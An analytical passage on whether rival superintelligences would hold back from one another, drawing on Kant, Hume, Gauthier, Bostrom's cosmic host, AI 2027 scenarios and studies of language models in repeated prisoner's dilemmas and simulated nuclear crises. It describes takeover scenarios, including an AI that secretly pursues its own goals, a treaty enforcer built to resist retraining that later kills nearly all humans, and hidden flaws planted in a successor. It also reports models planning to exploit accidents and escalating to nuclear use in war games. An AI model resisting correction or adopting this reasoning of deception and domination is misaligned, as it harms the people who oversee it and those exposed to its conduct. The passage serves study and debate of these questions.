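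Bargaining over the weights may reward ruthlessness too. In *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a fictional scenario by the AI Futures Project, three AIs divide up space. Two of them, Agent-4 and Deep-2, would probably lose a war against the third, Elara-3, which serves the United States. They still get 75% of space between them because Elara-3 hates the destruction a war would cause and would rather have a small share than risk everything.

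Repeated compromises could leave an AI with little of its original goal. Miller and colleagues suggest that if thousands of AIs compete at the edge of survival, each will gain by giving up a bit more of what it wanted to become a more attractive partner. Eventually all of them would have nearly the same goals, which would end their disagreements, but those goals might be ones that none of them originally wanted.

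### Compelling a neighbour to accept a common law

People mostly solve these problems by living under an authority that enforces their agreements. In *The Doctrine of Right* (1797), Immanuel Kant argued that people who cannot avoid contact with one another have a duty to enter a legal order of this kind, and that each may force the others to join.

Kant's reason was that even well-meaning neighbours without a common law will act on their own views of what is right, and when these conflict nobody has the authority to decide between them. A and B might each sincerely believe that they own the same galaxy. He also thought that nobody has to respect another's possessions without an assurance that the other will respect theirs, and that only a common authority can give everyone this assurance.

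The argument requires no agreement about what is good. In *Toward Perpetual Peace* (1795), Kant claimed that even a nation of intelligent devils could set up a working state. Each devil would want laws for its own protection while secretly hoping to exempt itself, and well-designed institutions would make their selfish aims check one another. Rival superintelligences fit this description quite well.

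Kant allows A to make B submit to a law that binds them both, but not to make B obey A. He also mentioned that a neighbour who refuses to join them under such a law could move away instead. That was seldom practical in eighteenth-century Europe, but an AI might be able to leave for another galaxy. He did not think that states may force one another into a world state, because each already has a lawful constitution. He proposed a league that its members could leave. It is unclear whether a superintelligence with its own territory is more like a lawless individual or a state.

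A community that inflicts suffering would have trouble claiming the protection Kant gave to states if its victims have no legal standing there. But Kant thought only rational beings have rights, so captives who could reason would have a claim to the protection of a common law, unlike animals or digital minds that could suffer but not reason.

### An enforcer that both sides build

Rivals that cooperate only out of self-interest, like Kant's nation of devils, still need an enforcer that neither side controls. In *AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025, two superintelligences agree to divide space between them. Safer-4 works for the United States, and DeepCent-2 is a Chinese system that is secretly pursuing its own goals. Because they do not trust each other at all, they design a third AI, Consensus-1, which puts enforcing their treaty above any later order or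 attempt to retrain it. They also design chips that can run only Consensus-1, and both countries replace their old chips with these at the same pace.

Replacing the chips gradually removes the need for trust. If each side starts with 100 units of military computing power and one breaks the treaty after both have replaced 30% of their chips, its remaining 70 units face the rival's 100 plus the 30 in its own territory that now enforce the treaty. The danger is greatest at the beginning, when the odds are still even, so the AIs can replace the most important chips first. Unequal sides are harder to protect. If one began with 200 units and the other with 100, the stronger side would keep its advantage until both had replaced a quarter of their chips.

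Either side could hide a few data centres. But the other ending of AI 2027 explains that once most of a country's infrastructure runs the new AI, that infrastructure will search for whatever its former owner has hidden.

The transition is harder in the AI Futures Project's later scenario, where the AIs need nearly a year to make enough of the new chips. For the first few months, the treaty's members shut down about 90% of the world's AI computing power and cut the fast connections between the remaining chips, while the intelligence services look for hidden chips. Tamper-resistant devices then let auditors confirm that servers are not training new AIs, and the data centres gradually reopen. Human governments would face similar difficulties. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (Scher, 2025) proposes an international body to enforce limits on AI development, but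 Scher concedes that harmless and dangerous AI work can be hard to tell apart. IFP, an American think tank, recommends that the United States and China use their AI dialogue to prepare verification measures in advance.

These scenarios are fiction, so at most they show that the mechanism is coherent. The mechanism assumes that the AIs already know how to build a successor that reliably does what they intend, and even in the later scenario they are not entirely confident that they have succeeded. Each AI also has a reason to hide a flaw in the successor that only it can exploit, and the more intelligent AI is more likely to get away with it. The scenario's author first tried an ending without Consensus-1, then one in which it enforced a treaty protecting the interests of many nations. Both ran into problems, but the author did not know whether this reflected a fact about the world or a lack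 of imagination.

An enforcer that nobody can resist is also a singleton by Bostrom's definition. A commenter on *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control* described Consensus-1 as ruling Earth, with a robotic police force to stop anyone from taking more than their share of space. The world would no longer be multipolar, even though the parties would keep their separate goals and domains.

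### A federation of bounded AIs

Tang's federation of local AIs is meant to keep the peace without a ruler at the top. Besides common rules, it relies on subsidiarity, the principle that the most local level able to solve a problem should solve it. A national AI would leave a city's AI alone unless the city could not handle a problem itself.

She does not assume that these AIs will be modest by nature. Their makers would limit their resources, have them sign pacts against expansion and give them expiry dates. An AI that wanted a wider role would need fresh democratic approval. People would also belong to several overlapping communities, so that no AI could dominate any of them completely. The suffering community, with its closed network and single persuasive AI, is almost exactly what this arrangement is meant to prevent.

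One commenter doubted that such a system could last, because an AI without limits would have a huge advantage over AIs that accept them. Tang agreed for cases where attacking is easier than defending. She proposed developing technology that favours defenders, so that cooperation becomes the most successful strategy.

Defence alone may only delay the problem. In an invented example, 20 bounded AIs grow by 5% a year, while an unbounded one that starts the same size as each of them grows by 10%. The unbounded AI would be as large as all the others combined after about 64 years. If the others could hold out against an attacker ten times their combined size, it would take about 114 years to reach that size. To stop it permanently, they would have to limit its growth or grow faster themselves. If it had never signed a pact against expansion, limiting its growth by force would be a preventive attack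 on a rival that had so far harmed nobody.

Trade might reduce the temptation to abandon mutual restraint. Foresight Institute's *WELCOME NEW PLAYERS* argues for a framework in which many different intelligences hold one another in check, much as the branches of government do under the US Constitution. An AI that is small compared with all the others combined benefits from their work, so it has a reason to maintain the framework. It would lose that reason if it grew large enough to do everything for itself.

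### Conventions and sanctions

In *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt* (2025), Joel Leibo of Google DeepMind and colleagues rejected the idea that peaceful coexistence depends on eventual moral agreement. They saw no need for what they called the axiom of rational convergence, the assumption that rational agents would converge on one ethics under ideal conditions, and they doubted it was true. They argued that people with lasting disagreements live together because they have conventions about what is appropriate in each setting and sanction those who break them.

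A convention can work without agreement on why it is right. Two AIs may stay on their own sides of an arbitrary line between two stars because each expects the other to, and because crossing it brings trouble. They may do this even if one thinks borders are sacred and the other thinks they are a convenient way to make more paperclips.

Sanctions let many weak agents restrain a stronger one. In the prisoner's dilemma, an AI gains 2 by betraying a partner that holds back. If ten others each respond by refusing a trade worth 0.3 to the betrayer, it loses 3, so the betrayal leaves it worse off. But if each of the ten also loses 0.1 by refusing, each would rather leave the punishment to the others. The convention therefore also has to count trading with a betrayer as a breach, and the AIs have to be able to see who trades with whom.

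Leibo and colleagues were mainly concerned with AI systems that have to fit into human societies with many different values. Rival superintelligences could depend less on one another's approval than people do. Conventions also tend to protect those who can impose sanctions. A convention could settle the paperclip dispute, but victims on a slaughter line can't penalize anyone by refusing to trade, so no convention will cover them unless other agents choose to act on their behalf.

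### When enforcement is itself an intervention

An enforcer changes what a rival can do, so it intervenes by definition. Its intervention is easiest to justify against an AI that agreed to the enforcer. If A and B together build an enforcer, Consensus-1, and B then attacks A, Consensus-1 can disable B's weapons on grounds that B accepted. Even Hobbes would regard B's attack as an injustice, because a common power can now compel both sides to keep their covenant.

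B may have agreed only because A threatened it. Hobbes thought that promises made out of fear are still binding, but most people would disagree if one side had created the danger to extract the promise. An agreement that left B better off than if A had never approached it would be much easier to defend.

Enforcement against outsiders is harder to justify. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a proposal for governments that want to prevent anyone from building superintelligence, would have its members help stop development in states that have not joined. A single outsider could defeat the purpose of such a treaty, so the practical case for including everyone is strong. Kant's argument might permit compelling the outsider to join, but only on the same terms as the founders and with the same say over the rules. A treaty that gave its founders 90% of the galaxies and defined every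 newcomer as a criminal would fail this test.

A treaty between AIs may harm people who don't know what it contains. In the ending of AI 2027 in which neither AI shares human values, Consensus-1 is a compromise between the two AIs. People celebrate it as a peace agreement, and in 2030 it kills nearly all of them. One reader of the later AI Futures Project scenario objected that its picture of Consensus-1 as an impartial arbiter assumes humans are still in charge.

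A perfectly faithful enforcer could also be unjust. If the suffering AI and its neighbour had agreed to respect each other's borders, Consensus-1 would defend the slaughter lines against any rescue, even if the neighbour later regretted the agreement. The treaty could make an exception for rescues, but the suffering AI would presumably refuse to sign it.

The parties could also let the treaty expire so that they could correct such mistakes. A known expiry date would bring back the last-round problem, because each side would have a reason to attack just before the end. Giving the treaty a 1% chance of lapsing each year would be safer, because neither side would know which year would be the last. This would lower an AI's δ from 0.95 to about 0.94, which is still well above 0.5, so it could go on holding back.

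## Whether the stronger side has reason to hold back

Treaties, repeated dealings and jointly built enforcers restrain an AI that could lose a lot by fighting, but they do much less to restrain one that can win quickly and with few losses. In the earlier example of repeated dealings, no amount of patience made restraint the better choice once a surprise attack had a two-thirds chance of destroying the victim.

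Bargaining doesn't help the weaker side much either. Suppose A has a 99% chance of beating B and would lose only 0.1% of the prize by fighting. A then expects 98.9% of the prize from war, so both sides would still prefer some settlements to war, but these leave B with at most about 1%. If A also had to use 2% of the prize to guard against B as long as B existed, A would rather fight even if B offered to give up everything.

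### Creatures too weak to resist

Hobbes could argue that peace was in everyone's interest because he thought people were roughly equal. Even the weakest person can kill the strongest, by plotting in secret or by joining others in the same danger. Both methods might fail against a superintelligence that kept copies of itself in many star systems and was stronger than all its rivals combined.

In *Of Justice*, a section of his *Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), Hume considered what happens without this equality. He used "justice" mainly to mean respect for property and promises, and he thought it was a virtue only because it is useful. If everything were as plentiful as air, nobody would need property. After a shipwreck, people may grab whatever keeps them afloat, whoever owns it.

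Hume then imagined a species that lives among humans and can reason, but is too weak in body and mind to resist us or make us feel its resentment. He thought common humanity would require us to treat them gently, but that we would owe them no justice. They could own nothing against our will, since "our permission is the only tenure" by which they would hold their possessions. *Hume on Resentment* points out that such creatures could obey orders, hand things over and resent their inferior position. They would still have no part in the conventions that create rights.

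Zagorac calls this passage controversial in *Hume's Humanity and the Protection of the Vulnerable*. Hume thought it described our relation to animals. He added that Europeans had been tempted to imagine themselves as far above American Indians as humans are above animals, and had abandoned both justice and humanity in dealing with them. He also wrote that men in many countries had reduced women to something like slavery, but that women could usually break up the men's alliance through charm and persuasion. A weak superintelligence might likewise turn some of a stronger one's copies against the rest.

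On Hume's view, a far stronger AI could take over a rival's paperclip factory without injustice, provided it was gentle and did not, for example, torture the rival. But the duty to be gentle comes from compassion, which a superintelligence may not have.

Equal strength would not always secure justice either. Hume thought that someone who fell among ruffians could consider only his own survival, and that a nation at war with enemies who followed no rules had to abandon the rules too. A superintelligence that observed no limits could therefore lose the protection of justice, however strong it was.

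### Gauthier's bargain

In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), the philosopher David Gauthier tried to show that self-interest alone gives people reason to be moral. He compared a straightforward maximizer, which breaks an agreement whenever it would gain by doing so, with a constrained maximizer, which keeps agreements with others who are disposed to keep theirs, even when it could gain by cheating. Gauthier thought constrained maximizers would do better, because people can partly tell who is disposed to cheat and refuse to cooperate with them.

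In the prisoner's dilemma, two constrained maximizers that recognise each other get 3 each. A cheat gets 5 if its partner trusts it and 1 if its partner sees through it. If the probability of being seen through is d, the cheat expects 5 − 4d, so cheating is worse than cooperating only if d is above 0.5. A superintelligence could probably fool a much weaker mind nearly every time, so it would gain by cheating weaker minds while still dealing honestly with its equals.

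The weaker side must also offer more than the stronger side would gain by destroying it. Say A gets 10 units of energy if it ignores B, 12 if they trade, and 15 if it dismantles B for parts. A does best by dismantling B, even if it would be an honest trading partner. If the parts brought it only 11, A would choose to trade.

Gauthier did include a rule against predation, adapted from Locke's proviso. It forbids making others worse off, except when necessary to avoid becoming worse off oneself. Lehning (1990) explains in *Right Constraints?* that others count as worse off if they have less than they could expect in one's absence, and that the rule does not require anyone to make others better off. Dismantling B breaks the rule because B would be intact if A did not exist, and A could have 10 units without dismantling B.

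However, Gauthier's bargainers accept this rule because they want to cooperate with one another. An AI that gets 15 from B's parts and at most 12 from cooperating with B has no such motive, so the rule doesn't protect B when B most needs protection.

The rule may not protect B's share of the universe either. If B did not exist, A might reach 100 empty star systems and use them all. If A also reaches them first when B does exist, giving any to B would leave A worse off than it would have been without B. The rule then seems to let A keep all 100, though not to let A force B to work in A's factories.

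Gauthier's terms are also those the parties would have accepted in an imagined negotiation. An AI may have reason to keep a promise that won it a partner, but it is hard to see why an AI that cares only about its own goals should keep a promise it never made. The terms would also protect an unconscious machine with something to trade, but not captives on a slaughter line, unless one of the bargainers cared about them.

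### Orangutans

Foresight Institute's framework, in which many intelligences keep one another in check, also relies on voluntary cooperation. One reader objected that such cooperation has worked well for humans but badly for orangutans. Orangutans can do things that humans can't, but their skills are so little use to the human economy that humans take their forests instead of trading with them. Humans could be in the same position among superintelligences, and so could a superintelligence that fell far enough behind.

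Economists standardly reply that two parties can gain from trade even if one of them is worse at everything. But this shows only that A does better by trading with B than by ignoring it. If B's work brings A 1 unit a year, and A's own machines could make 5 with the energy B uses, A does better still by taking the energy.

Secure property rights would prevent that, but a much cleverer A could still offer deals that B would accept and later regret. To forbid such deals, someone would have to judge what is good for B, and voluntary exchange was supposed to make that judgment unnecessary.

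Some orangutans do live in protected forests, mainly because some humans care about them.

### Caring a little about the weak

A strong AI might also spare a weak one because of its own values. Carlsmith's nice agents give weight to what others want even when they could ignore it, and a tiny weight may be enough if the others need little. Suppose A has a billion star systems, all equally useful to it, and B needs just one. If A values B's survival a millionth as much as its billion systems, then B's survival is worth a thousand systems to A, while taking B's system would gain it only one.

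A's small concern for B protects B from A's greed, but it is unlikely to stop A from intervening if A hates what B does with its system, as A might hate the slaughter lines. A also has to care about what B wants, because if it cares only that B exists, it might preserve B in a museum.

The stronger side might also decide to share power. Yudkowsky considered a team of programmers who could use a superintelligence to impose their own values on the future. He proposed that they instead have it do what humanity as a whole would want if people were wiser and better informed, to the extent that their wishes agreed. His reasons included fairness and the idea that the programmers should act as they would want others to act in their place.

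Carlsmith thinks these reasons plausibly extend to AIs with different values that already share the world with us, at least if they are moral patients. Excluding them because they are not human would be prejudice, and excluding them because their values would make the future worse by our standards could also justify excluding many humans. A superintelligence that accepted this reasoning would give weaker rivals a say, but one that did not care about fairness would have no reason to.

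### Meeting someone stronger

Hume's masters can do as they like because their power is so secure that using it never has bad consequences for them. A superintelligence can rarely be sure that its own power is that secure. It may be the strongest power within a thousand light years and later meet a stronger one, which might want to know how the first had treated the weak.

Even a small chance of meeting a stronger power could give A reason to spare B. Suppose conquering B would add 1% to A's resources. A sees a 5% chance of meeting a power that could take everything it has, and thinks this power would be 40 percentage points more likely to spare A if A had spared B. Sparing B then saves A an expected 0.05 × 0.4 = 2% of its resources, twice what it gives up.

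But A has little basis for the 40 points. The stronger power may never learn what A did, or may not care. If it hates cruelty, it may even punish A for not stopping B's slaughter lines. Fear of a stronger power therefore gives A a better reason to refrain from robbing B than to refrain from rescuing B's victims.

How much this fear should influence A also depends on A's goals. Bostrom (2024) observes in *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host* that humans would much rather have one galaxy for certain than a 1% chance of getting 100. An AI with similar preferences would gain little by conquering its neighbours and would have a lot to lose if a stronger power later did the same to it. An AI that valued each additional galaxy as much as the first would have less reason to hold back.

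### Choices as evidence

Suppose A plays the prisoner's dilemma once against an exact copy of itself. The two cannot communicate, but they run the same program on the same information, so the copy will do whatever A does. A can expect a payoff of 3 if it holds back and 1 if it intervenes.

The same reasoning can apply to a rival that only resembles A. If the rival's move matches A's with probability m, A's expected payoff is 3m if it holds back and m + 5(1 − m) = 5 − 4m if it intervenes. Holding back is better if m is above about 0.71.

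If B is helpless, it can't respond in kind to what A does. But in a large enough universe, there are probably places where a stronger AI is deciding whether to conquer a helpless AI with A's values. If the stronger AI reasons much as A does, then A's decision to spare B is evidence that the stronger AI will hold back too. Suppose A gains 1 by conquering B and loses 10, by its own values, if the distant AI is conquered. Sparing B is then better by A's values if it raises the probability of restraint there by more than 10 percentage points. This idea is called evidential cooperation in large worlds.

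A's choice would not affect those distant places, so a causal decision theorist would tell A to ignore them. An evidential decision theorist would tell A to make whichever choice would be the best news about the world as a whole, including the parts A cannot affect. Philosophers still disagree about which is right.

Even on the evidential view, the argument for holding back works only if A believes that distant strong AIs reason like it. If A already knows a lot about how such AIs behave, its own choice adds little evidence about them. A also has to decide which policy its choice is evidence for. Other AIs like A might spare the weak in general but stop them from torturing anyone, and then the argument would give A no reason to leave the slaughter lines alone.

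### Tolerance and allies

Carlsmith also describes practical benefits of niceness. Tolerant societies attract people, and secure boundaries save resources that would otherwise go into conflict. Many European scientists, including Germans, helped build the American atomic bomb instead of working for the Nazis, and he thinks this had a lot to do with how the two sides treated people. The blogger Scott Alexander has portrayed niceness as a god of flowers and free love whose enemies somehow keep meeting with disaster.

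It is less clear whether niceness would remain an advantage after AGI. Carlsmith notes that it has often helped agents of roughly equal power live together, whereas Yudkowsky usually imagines either the AIs or the humans having all the power. A superintelligence could also build its own physicists instead of attracting them from elsewhere. Carlsmith still hesitates to dismiss the practical benefits of niceness, because humans and AIs may be comparably powerful, at least in expectation, at important stages along the way. If the AIs could expect a fair share of the future, they would have more reason to help bring it about.

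Whether the strongest superintelligence has reason to hold back depends largely on how far ahead it is. Suppose one superintelligence, A, has 40% of all military power and ten others have 6% each. If A attacks one of them, the other nine could be frightened into an alliance with 54%. If A leaves them alone, it might win over two of them and form an alliance with 52%. But if A had 90%, it would not need allies. An AI's tolerance while it is still rising is therefore weak evidence of what it will do once no alliance can stop it, because a rising AI has this incentive to be tolerant.

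### The cosmic host

Even an AI with 90% of the power in its own region may be weak by the standards of the universe. Bostrom's draft develops this possibility into an argument about how to build superintelligence, which runs roughly as follows:

1. There is probably a "cosmic host", one or more beings whose preferences and agreements dominate on the largest scale.
2. The host may care what happens in regions it does not directly control, and may be able to influence them.
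3. There may be cosmic norms, which the host supports.
4. We would have prudential and moral reasons to respect such norms.
5. So we have reason to design any superintelligence we build to be a "good cosmic citizen" that respects them too.

Bostrom gives several ways the first premise could be true. If we live in a simulation, somebody is running it. If the universe is infinite or extremely large, it probably contains other advanced civilisations. There may also be other universes or a god. A superintelligence that humans build later could also become part of the host.

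The host could influence a distant AI by predicting what the AI will do and basing its own conduct on that prediction. An AI that cared about the host's conduct would then have a reason to behave as the host wished. The host might also be able to intervene directly but choose not to. Bostrom compares this restraint to that of parents who hope their child will take over the family farm but might not use a drug that guaranteed it, out of respect for the child's autonomy.

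On the third premise, Bostrom admits that the members of the host might conflict with one another. But advanced civilisations might come to want similar things, or coordinate by predicting one another's choices. Even two countries at war may both wish that somebody strong enough would make them stop.

The prudential reason to respect these norms is that the host may give better treatment to those who follow them. Bostrom offers three possible grounds for a moral reason.

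The constitutive ground is that moral truths may partly consist in cosmic norms, or in an idealized version of them. Breaking the norms would then be wrong in itself. But if AIs devoted to causing suffering dominated the cosmos, their norms might endorse the slaughter lines. A defender of this view would have to explain why idealizing the norms would remove the cruelty.

The derivative ground for restraint is that ordinary morality already gives us reasons to defer to others. If everyone else in a sleeping compartment on a train wants the window open, a passenger may have a moral reason to leave it open, even if he is strong enough to get his way. A visitor may have a similar reason to follow the rules of the house. This is the ground that applies most directly to a strong AI, though the AI, unlike the passenger, might have to guess what the others want.

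The epistemic ground is that if moral truths do not depend on what anyone thinks, the host is more likely to know them than we are, since it knows far more than we do in nearly every other field. This is hard to reconcile with Bostrom's own orthogonality thesis, which implies that the host's technology is only weak evidence that it does what is right, so we may learn little about morality from its conduct.

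Bostrom does not claim to know what the norms are. He expects a good citizen could use some of its resources for its own purposes, but could not decide alone how much say it should have. Civilisations might get equal votes, or votes in proportion to their energy. When members of the host fight, a good citizen might provide aid and propose settlements, though he warns that clumsy meddling can make matters worse.

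### What the argument assumes about aliens

A 2026 critique of Bostrom's draft lists five assumptions the argument makes about advanced civilisations. The civilisations must be rational in a way that lets us predict them, at least some must be able to coordinate, and they must have stable preferences about the cosmos at large. Some of these preferences must give others a reason to comply, and a superintelligence must be able to discover those preferences. If each assumption were 70% likely given the ones before it, the chance that all were true would be about 17%.

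Many civilisations might not care what their neighbours do. Some might hide from possible enemies, and others might shut themselves down for billions of years until the universe is cooler and computation takes less energy. An octopus is intelligent and has dextrous arms but does not build radio telescopes. An alien mind could also be well adapted to its surroundings without any preferences about the cosmos or interest in treaties.

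Distance would also make norms hard to establish. A message may take thousands of years to arrive, so civilisations could probably enforce only simple rules, if any. They could avoid the delay by predicting one another, but this works only if they reason in similar enough ways.

The critique also distinguishes norms from domination. A norm lasts because several parties expect one another to follow it. If a rule holds only because a much stronger party can impose it with almost no effort, obeying it may be prudent, but there is less moral reason to do so. A strong AI facing such a host would be in the position of Hume's powerless creatures.

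Finally, a superintelligence might not be able to work out by thought alone whether the host exists or what it wants, and might need astronomical evidence. A follow-up, *ECL-pilled models write constitutions for ASI* (2026), tests whether language models can be steered toward cosmic norms, but such tests are evidence about the models, not about aliens.

An AI in this position might think the host is 10% likely to punish it for overriding B and 10% likely to punish it for leaving B's victims to suffer. If the punishments were equally severe, these risks would cancel out, and the AI would have to decide about the slaughter lines on other grounds. It is much harder to imagine a host that would punish the AI for failing to seize a peaceful neighbour's paperclip factory, so even a slight fear of the host counts against seizing it.

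## How present AI systems behave toward rivals

Nobody can yet observe two superintelligences dealing with each other, so the closest evidence comes from language models, which are AI systems trained on large amounts of human writing. Researchers have had these models play one another in games where each can gain at the other's expense, and have tested whether they can be persuaded to defer to powers greater than themselves.

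### Prisoner's dilemmas that may end at any time

Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, ran seven tournaments of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, with the same payoffs as the table near the start. Six began with 24 players: two copies each of ten standard strategies, such as tit for tat and grim trigger, a model from OpenAI, and a model from Google. Each tournament had five phases. In each phase, everyone played everyone else, and then the more successful strategies gained copies and the less successful ones lost them. The models made 31,949 moves in all and wrote a short explanation before each one.

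After every round, the match had a fixed chance of ending, which was stated in the prompt. For a player that wants as many points as possible, this chance determines δ. Against a grim trigger, restraint therefore earns more points than immediate betrayal when the chance of ending is 10% or 25%. When it is 75%, betrayal earns more, with about 5.3 points over the match on average, compared with 4 for restraint.

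| Chance that the match ends after each round | δ | Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated | GPT-4o mini cooperated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.90 | 85.2% | 87.6% |
| 25% | 0.75 | 76.8% | 87.1% |
| 75% | 0.25 | 2.2% | 95.7% |

Google's Gemini did roughly what the theory recommends. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini cooperated most when it had least to gain by it, and died out by the third phase of the 75% tournament. Gemini grew from 2 copies to 16, and a version of tit for tat that opens with a betrayal took the other 8 places. The two models' average scores per move were almost equal (2.21 and 2.17), but GPT-4o mini earned its average only in the first two phases, when it could still meet cooperative players.

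GPT-4o mini's behaviour looks more like the result of bad calculation than a principled refusal to betray anyone. The prompt told it to maximize its own score, and it justified its choices by that score. In one explanation, it noted the 75% chance that the match would end, then chose to cooperate because this could build trust if the match went on. Gemini once cooperated because it miscalculated the expected length of such a match as 4 rounds instead of 1.33. Payne and Alloui-Cros see such mistakes as evidence that the models' written reasoning shapes their moves.

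The seventh tournament had four copies each of Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o mini, Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku, a program that estimates its opponent's strategy, and a player that moves at random. Each match had a 10% chance of ending after each round, and all three language models cooperated in more than 92% of their moves. Much of this cooperation came from matches in which neither player had yet betrayed the other, since after a round in which both players cooperated, each model cooperated again at least 98% of the time.

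The models' responses to betrayal are more relevant to rivalry. After an opponent exploited it, Claude cooperated in the next round 63% of the time, compared with 47% for GPT-4o mini and 9% for Gemini. Claude finished with 5 copies, GPT-4o mini with 3 and Gemini with 6, so Claude survived despite being the most forgiving, but it did not win. In another tournament, where a random player kept returning, Gemini forgave 11% of betrayals instead of 3%, and GPT-4o mini forgave 23% instead of 16%. Forgiving more often makes sense there because a betrayal is more likely to be random.

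Each tournament ran only once and started with two copies of each player, so a few lucky matches could decide which strategies survived. The cooperation rates are therefore more reliable than the final populations. The models were also small, even for their time.

### Simulated nuclear crises

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) used stronger models and a game with higher stakes. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers modelled loosely on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models played six games and each model played one game against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, both sides chose at the same time from 30 options, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Each side also announced an intention, which did not have to match its action.

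The scenario set a deadline in twelve of the 21 games. The wins and losses below come from the 18 games between different models, but the last column also includes the games that models played against themselves.

| Model | No deadline (won–lost) | Deadline (won–lost) | Games in which it used nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6–0 | 2–4 | 86% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0–4 | 6–2 | 64% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1–3 | 3–5 | 79% |

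At least one side used nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. Most of this use was tactical, meaning limited strikes rather than an attack on the rival's whole country. No model chose any of the eight options that conceded something to the rival, even when it was losing badly. The mildest action any model took was to return to the starting position, which happened in about 7% of moves.

Threats seldom worked. After one side took a nuclear-level action (anything from raising the alert level to launching a strike), the other de-escalated 25% of the time. Measuring the threats' effect would also require knowing how often rivals de-escalated without being threatened.

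GPT-5.2 changed the most. Without a deadline, it announced restraint and followed through, and its rivals learned that they could safely escalate. Its larger nuclear arsenal in these games didn't help because nobody expected it to be used. With a deadline, it used nuclear weapons in every game. In one game, it held back for 18 turns, and Gemini predicted that it would stay below the nuclear threshold. GPT-5.2 then ordered several nuclear strikes, which it described as "strictly limited to military targets".

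This resembles the last-round problem. But the deadlines came with particular scenarios, so their effect is hard to separate from that of the story. The sample is also small. GPT-5.2 played twelve games against other models, eight of them with deadlines, and all six of its wins came in those eight. If deadlines made no difference, this would happen by chance about 3% of the time. Payne acknowledges both problems, but thinks the models' behaviour was consistent enough across scenarios for the deadline to be the likely cause.

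Claude was more calculating. When it announced a mild action, it took that action 84% of the time. Once it had escalated further, it usually did more than it had announced. This may be less effective as deception than it sounds. Each side saw the other's announcement only after both had moved, so an announcement could build a reputation but could not mislead the rival about the move it accompanied.

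### Accidents and fear

The game also included accidents. A nuclear-level action had a 5–15% chance of turning into something more drastic, and only the side that had taken it knew this was unintended. Accidents happened in 86% of games. A side could have explained the accident in its public statement, although its rival might not have believed it. In several passages of reasoning that Payne quotes, the models instead planned to exploit the confusion. Gemini, for example, reasoned that an accident had made it look more reckless than it was and that it could use this reputation to keep its gains.

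Two of the three all-out nuclear wars began with accidents. GPT-5.2 had chosen an extended nuclear campaign in one game and a final nuclear warning in the other, and the game escalated both to all-out war. Some of the paper's footnotes contradict the main text by describing all-out war as GPT-5.2's own choice. Gemini started the third war deliberately, on the fourth turn of a scenario in which each side feared that the other would strike first. In the same scenario, Claude once recognised that both sides might be mistaking defensive preparations for an attack, and it de-escalated. So the models can fall into the reciprocal fear that Schelling described, but they can also recognise it and de-escalate. In another game, against a copy of itself, Claude saw a similar spiral and escalated massively anyway because it did not want to look weak.

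### How much the game put into the models' mouths

The rules explain some of this aggression. On each turn, the side that had escalated further gained territory in proportion to the difference, and a large enough lead won the game outright. A model that conceded would normally lose territory, so the fact that none conceded is weaker evidence of a general unwillingness to compromise than it first appears. The models would have had more reason to concede if they could trade one thing for another, as in the bargaining model, but territory was a single quantity that one side could gain only at the other's expense.

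Some of the models' reasoning also came from the prompts. Payne found that in every game about a rising and a declining power, models argued for acting before the balance of power shifted. But one side had read in the scenario that its opportunity might not come again. Gemini often described its unpredictability as a deliberate tool, and the description of one of the leaders said he was unpredictable and made decisions with bravado. Payne replies that each model played both leaders and kept its own style in either role. This is a good reason to think the models differ, but some of the wording of their explanations still came from the prompts.

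In the games between copies, Claude against Claude resorted to nuclear weapons on the fourth turn and was over by the seventh, while GPT-5.2 against GPT-5.2 lasted all 40 turns without either side using any. Payne concludes that rivals who find each other's threats credible may escalate faster. However, the scenario could explain the difference, because the Claude game was about a shift in power and the GPT-5.2 game was about the credibility of an alliance. Claude's game is also poor evidence against the argument that exact copies should cooperate, because the two copies had different roles, armies and instructions.

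GPT-5.2's game against itself was the only one of the 21 without a nuclear strike. One side slowly lost territory, which counts as failure under the rules, though most governments would presumably prefer that to a nuclear war. Payne assumed that each leader was trying to keep its state secure but did not write this goal into the game, so GPT-5.2's restraint may have reflected different priorities rather than poor strategy.

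He suspects that the restraint comes from training in which human raters reward answers they find helpful and harmless. Outsiders can't confirm this without knowing how OpenAI trained the model. If he is right, the training raised GPT-5.2's threshold for escalating and affected how it escalated, but did not rule escalation out. Even when it used nuclear weapons, GPT-5.2 tried to spare population centres, while Gemini threatened to destroy them. A developer that tested GPT-5.2 only in games without deadlines would have thought it much safer than it was.

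### The same companies in both studies

Payne sees striking parallels between how the models behaved in the crises and how their predecessors played the prisoner's dilemma. The parallel is reasonable for Gemini, which was quick to exploit others in both, but weaker for Claude and OpenAI's models. Claude was the most forgiving model in the prisoner's dilemma and the one most often willing to use nuclear weapons in the crises. OpenAI's earlier model cooperated more as the end approached, while its later one became far more aggressive.

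The models and games were different, so neither study refutes the other. But a superintelligence trying to predict a rival could learn little from how an earlier system by the same maker behaved in another kind of conflict.

A superintelligence might hope to learn more by reading its rival's reasoning, as programs do in games where they inspect each other's code before moving. But the models' written explanations are a less reliable guide to their behavior than a program's code. In the games without deadlines, GPT-5.2 correctly explained that its rivals were exploiting its restraint, but kept holding back. Gemini wrote that GPT-5.2's empty threats might hide preparations for a real strike, but still predicted that no strike would come. A reader of these explanations alone would have expected GPT-5.2 to change course and Gemini to be on its guard.

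### Asking models to defer to cosmic norms

*Cosmic Host Moral Parliament* describes a different sort of experiment, prompted by Bostrom's argument about the cosmic host. Six simulated delegates drew up constitutions, documents that set out how an AI should behave. Five spoke for human traditions, such as Kantian ethics and consequentialism, and the sixth spoke for the cosmic host. The sixth delegate's share of the vote ranged from 0% to 90%.

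The researcher then placed a constitution in each model's prompt and asked the model to choose what to do in 30 stories. Each story offered answers that favoured human welfare, the reduction of suffering or the supposed cosmic norms. According to *ECL-pilled models write constitutions for ASI*, Gemini was the only leading closed model that the constitutions could easily steer. Anthropic's models kept favouring the humans at hand, and OpenAI's kept favouring the reduction of suffering.

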